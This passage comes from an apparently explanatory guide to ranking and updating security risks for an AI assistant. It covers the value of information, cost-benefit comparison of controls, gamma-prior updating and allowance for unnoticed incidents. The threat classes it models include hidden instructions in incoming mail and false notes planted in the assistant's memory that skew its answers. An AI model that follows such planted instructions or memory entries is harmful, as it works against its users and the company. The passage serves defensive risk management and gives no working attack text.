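| A's chance of success: 1% or 3% | $30,000 (defend B) | $30,000 (either) | $30,000 | $0 |
| B's chance of success: 10% or 50% | $20,000 (defend A) | $50,000 (defend B) | $35,000 | $5,000 |
| B's attempts per year: 0.1 or 0.9 | $20,000 (defend A) | $54,000 (defend B) | $37,000 | $7,000 |

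Learning A's chance of success would not improve this choice, because defending B is at least as good whatever that chance is. The team can still measure it for other reasons.

The last column shows what decision analysts call the expected value of partial perfect information. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) points out that this value is an upper limit on what any real test of the estimate is worth, since a real test leaves some uncertainty. *A guide to Value of Information methods for prioritising research* (2019) notes that a low value is therefore enough to rule out further research on the estimate.

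For class B, 80 test attacks would take about 960 hours. Even at $50 an hour, they would cost $48,000, far more than the $5,000 a year that perfect knowledge of the success rate would be worth. The team should start by searching public records for past compromises of similar packages, which might take a few days and would improve the more valuable estimate.

Learning both of B's figures would be worth $7,500, less than the $12,000 sum of their separate values, because either one alone is often enough to make the choice. For other decisions, two figures can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. To value a test with a fixed number of attacks, the team would average the gain over the results the test might produce. *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026) calls this the expected value of sample information.

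Perhaps no single estimate settles the ranking. In the nine cyber scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage contributed about equally to the uncertainty in total risk.

### Ranking defences instead of risks

The largest risk isn't always the best one to spend money on. Suppose a $5,000 control would halve the losses from A, and a $40,000 control would halve those from B:

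| Control | Loss avoided per year | Cost per year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| For A | $20,000 | $5,000 | Saves $15,000 |
| For B | $30,000 | $40,000 | Costs $10,000 |

B ranks first as a risk, but only the control for A saves more than it costs. If the $40,000 were a single payment for three years of protection, the control for B would cost about $13,000 a year and save a net $17,000 a year. The team should compare costs and savings over the same period.

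The table treats $40,000 and $60,000 as averages, but in the simulation they were medians. The average of a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 is about 1.65 times its median, because a few very high values pull it up. B's average expected loss would then be about $99,000. Halving it would save $49,500, so the $40,000 control would save a net $9,500 instead of costing a net $10,000. Anyone who provides a figure for a spending decision should say whether it is a median or an average.

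A company may also have good reason to buy a control that costs more than it saves on average. If a $400,000 loss would bankrupt it, paying $40,000 a year to halve the chance of that loss could be sensible.

Choosing defences one at a time from the top of a list can waste money. Suppose the team has time for two of the three defences already described. Filtering incoming text saves $32,500 a year. Removing the assistant's permission to send mail and delaying the installation of new package versions each save $30,000 a year.

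The filter ranks first, and the delay and the permission change tie for second. But the filter and the delay together save $62,500, while the filter and the permission change together save only $47,500, because the filter and the permission change reduce the same losses from A.

Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, shows that working down a priority list does not achieve the greatest benefit when the effects of defences are uncertain and correlated. For example, two filters built on the same language model may both fail against the same wording. Cox recommends choosing the whole set of defences together, as an investor chooses a portfolio.

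### Updating the estimates after launch

Once the assistant is running, the team can revise its estimates of successful attacks per year. The 3/n bound from a record with no incidents is the same for every attack class, but the team can start from a different estimate for each class when it updates.

A convenient starting point is a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities that has two parameters, a shape and a rate. Its mean is the shape divided by the rate. If incidents arrive independently at a constant rate, the update takes two additions:

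new shape = old shape + number of incidents

new rate = old rate + years of observation

Atwood (1994), in *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, recommends a shape of 0.5 for rare events when analysts have a rough idea of the average but know little else. Atwood intended the method for risk assessments, such as those of nuclear plants, where people with various agendas will challenge any strong assumption. With this shape, a rate of 0.5 gives class A the earlier mean of one success a year, and a rate of 3.33 gives class B a mean of 0.15. These priors carry the same weight as observing half an incident in half a year for A and half an incident in 3.33 years for B.

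After two years without an incident of either kind, A's mean falls to 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 successes a year and B's to 0.5/5.33 = 0.09. A's expected loss drops from $40,000 to $8,000 and B's from $60,000 to $37,500. A's estimate falls much further because two years without an incident is stronger evidence against a rate of one a year than against a rate of one every seven years.

The estimate for A falls so far because the starting estimate was weak, with a 90% range from 0.004 to 3.8 successes a year. If mail logs and red-team tests gave the team better reason to expect one success a year, it could start with a shape and rate of 5. Two years without a success would then lower the mean only to 5/7, or 0.71. The team should choose the shape before the results arrive, since someone who chooses it afterwards can justify almost any ranking.

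The team can update the chance of success from test results in a similar way. For a chance with an expected value of 2%, Atwood's table gives a starting point equivalent to about 0.47 successes and 23 failures. If 100 new test emails all fail, the estimate falls from 2% to 0.47/123.5, or about 0.4%.

### Allowing for incidents nobody noticed

The update so far assumes that the company notices every incident. If it notices only a quarter of them, two years of observation count as half a year:

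new rate = old rate + share noticed × years of observation

| Share noticed | Recorded incidents of class A | A's successes per year | A's expected loss | B's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.2 | $8,000 | $37,500 |
| All | 1 | 0.6 | $24,000 | $37,500 |
| A quarter | 0 | 0.5 | $20,000 | $52,000 |
| A quarter | 1 | 1.5 | $60,000 | $52,000 |

The ranking depends on the share of incidents that staff notice as well as on the incidents recorded. A single recorded incident puts A ahead of B if staff notice only a quarter of incidents, but not if they notice all of them.

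Biologists who count birds and bats killed by wind turbines have the same problem. Dalthorp, Huso and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence of Absence software*, explain that finding no carcasses is convincing evidence of no deaths only if searchers would have found nearly all the carcasses. Monitoring teams therefore run experiments to measure the chance of finding a carcass, according to *Estimating wind turbine caused bird and bat fatality*. The calculation of that chance allows for carcasses that fall outside the search area or that scavengers remove.

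The security team can plant harmless attacks that succeed and count how many the monitoring staff notice. If staff notice five out of 20, the share is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 49%. With one recorded incident, the expected loss at the low end of that interval is nearly $90,000 for A and about $57,000 for B. At the high end, it is about $40,000 for A and about $46,000 for B, so B ranks first again. Twenty planted attacks are therefore too few to settle the order.

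Duplicate reports can also help estimate how many incidents go unreported. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses duplicate reports of the same problem in a city to estimate how readily residents report. The first report shows that the problem exists, so later ones can be used to measure the reporting rate. Suppose several employees could report the same malicious mail campaign, and reported campaigns get an average of 1.3 reports each. If employees report independently and at the same rate for every campaign, about 58% of campaigns got no report. The true share is probably higher, because some campaigns are harder to spot.

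The share of incidents that people notice can also differ between classes. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), slow, subtle harm is among the least likely to reach a public database. A false note in the assistant's memory that skews its answers for months fits that description, so the absence of recorded incidents is weaker evidence of low risk for C than for A.

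Some incidents are discovered late. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) develops corrections for the time victims take to discover and disclose attacks. If the company discovers only half of its incidents within a year, the most recent year should count for much less than a full year of observation. Otherwise, incidents may seem to be declining when they aren't.

### A review routine

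The team should date every estimate and store it with the class definition, the reasons and the evidence behind it. At each review it can then tell whether a class moved because of new evidence, a new definition or a change in the system. A yearly review is a reasonable minimum, with earlier ones when something important happens:

| Event | What to revise |
|---|---|
| A recorded incident in any class | Successes per year and loss per success |
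| A sharp rise in blocked attempts | Attempts |
| A public tool that automates the attack | Attempts and chance of success |
| A new model, tool or permission | Chance of success and loss |
| A compromise at a supplier | Attempts and chance of success for class B |
| A new kind of attack | The list of classes |

Numerical triggers are better than general instructions to watch for changes. At 50 class A attempts a year, the company should expect about four a month. If messages arrived independently, the company would see ten or more in a month by chance only about once in eight years. But messages from one campaign arrive together, so a trigger based on the number of campaigns would cause fewer false alarms.

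Each review should also score the previous forecasts. For yes/no questions, the team can use the Brier score, which rewards honesty and is better when lower. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance can expect a score of 0.16 if they forecast 20% and 0.20 if they forecast 0%.

The question must be about something the team will see. "Will hidden instructions succeed next year?" is a poor question if staff miss most successes. A better one is whether the company will record at least one such incident. With the original estimate for A and a quarter of incidents noticed, the forecast for the first year is

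1 − (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25))^0.5 ≈ 18%

If the team learns the outcome of only one forecast a year, it will take far too long to find out whether it is well calibrated. It can get more feedback by also forecasting blocked attempts, reported phishing emails and upcoming red-team results. For counts, the team can score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result, with higher scores being better. It should compare its scores with those of a simple rule, such as repeating last year's count. If the experts do no better than the rule, their estimates of attempts deserve less weight.

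Before using old incidents to predict new ones, the team has to check whether its defences have changed. *MAGIC* (2022), a method for estimating how likely cyber incidents are, uses separate calculations for organizations that change their defences after an incident and those that don't. Suppose the company responds to its recorded class A incident by adding a filter that stops half of the remaining attacks. A's expected loss falls from $60,000 to $30,000, back below B's. The incident is still good evidence that A was a larger risk before the filter than the team had thought.

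Attackers change too. Murray and colleagues mention Clop, a ransomware group that used to encrypt victims' files as well as steal them and now increasingly just steals them. Incidents can fall because defences improved or because attackers moved elsewhere, and the team can tell which by tracking attempts and success rates separately. If incidents halve while attempts stay the same, the defences have probably improved, but if attempts halve too, attackers may have turned to another class.

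Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that attackers often know things defenders don't, and that nobody can produce valid probabilities for actions that depend on that knowledge. This is a serious problem for class B if a skilled group is studying the company's suppliers. It matters less for mass mailings, because their senders know little about any one company and the team can count the mailings in the mail log. For determined attackers, the team can calculate the ranking for several assumed numbers of attempts and look for defences that are worth having in every case.

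The ranking also affects the evidence the company collects. If the team ranks class A first and monitors it more closely, the team will notice more class A incidents, which will seem to confirm the ranking. Planting the same number of harmless test attacks in every class each year would show how much of the increase comes from better monitoring.
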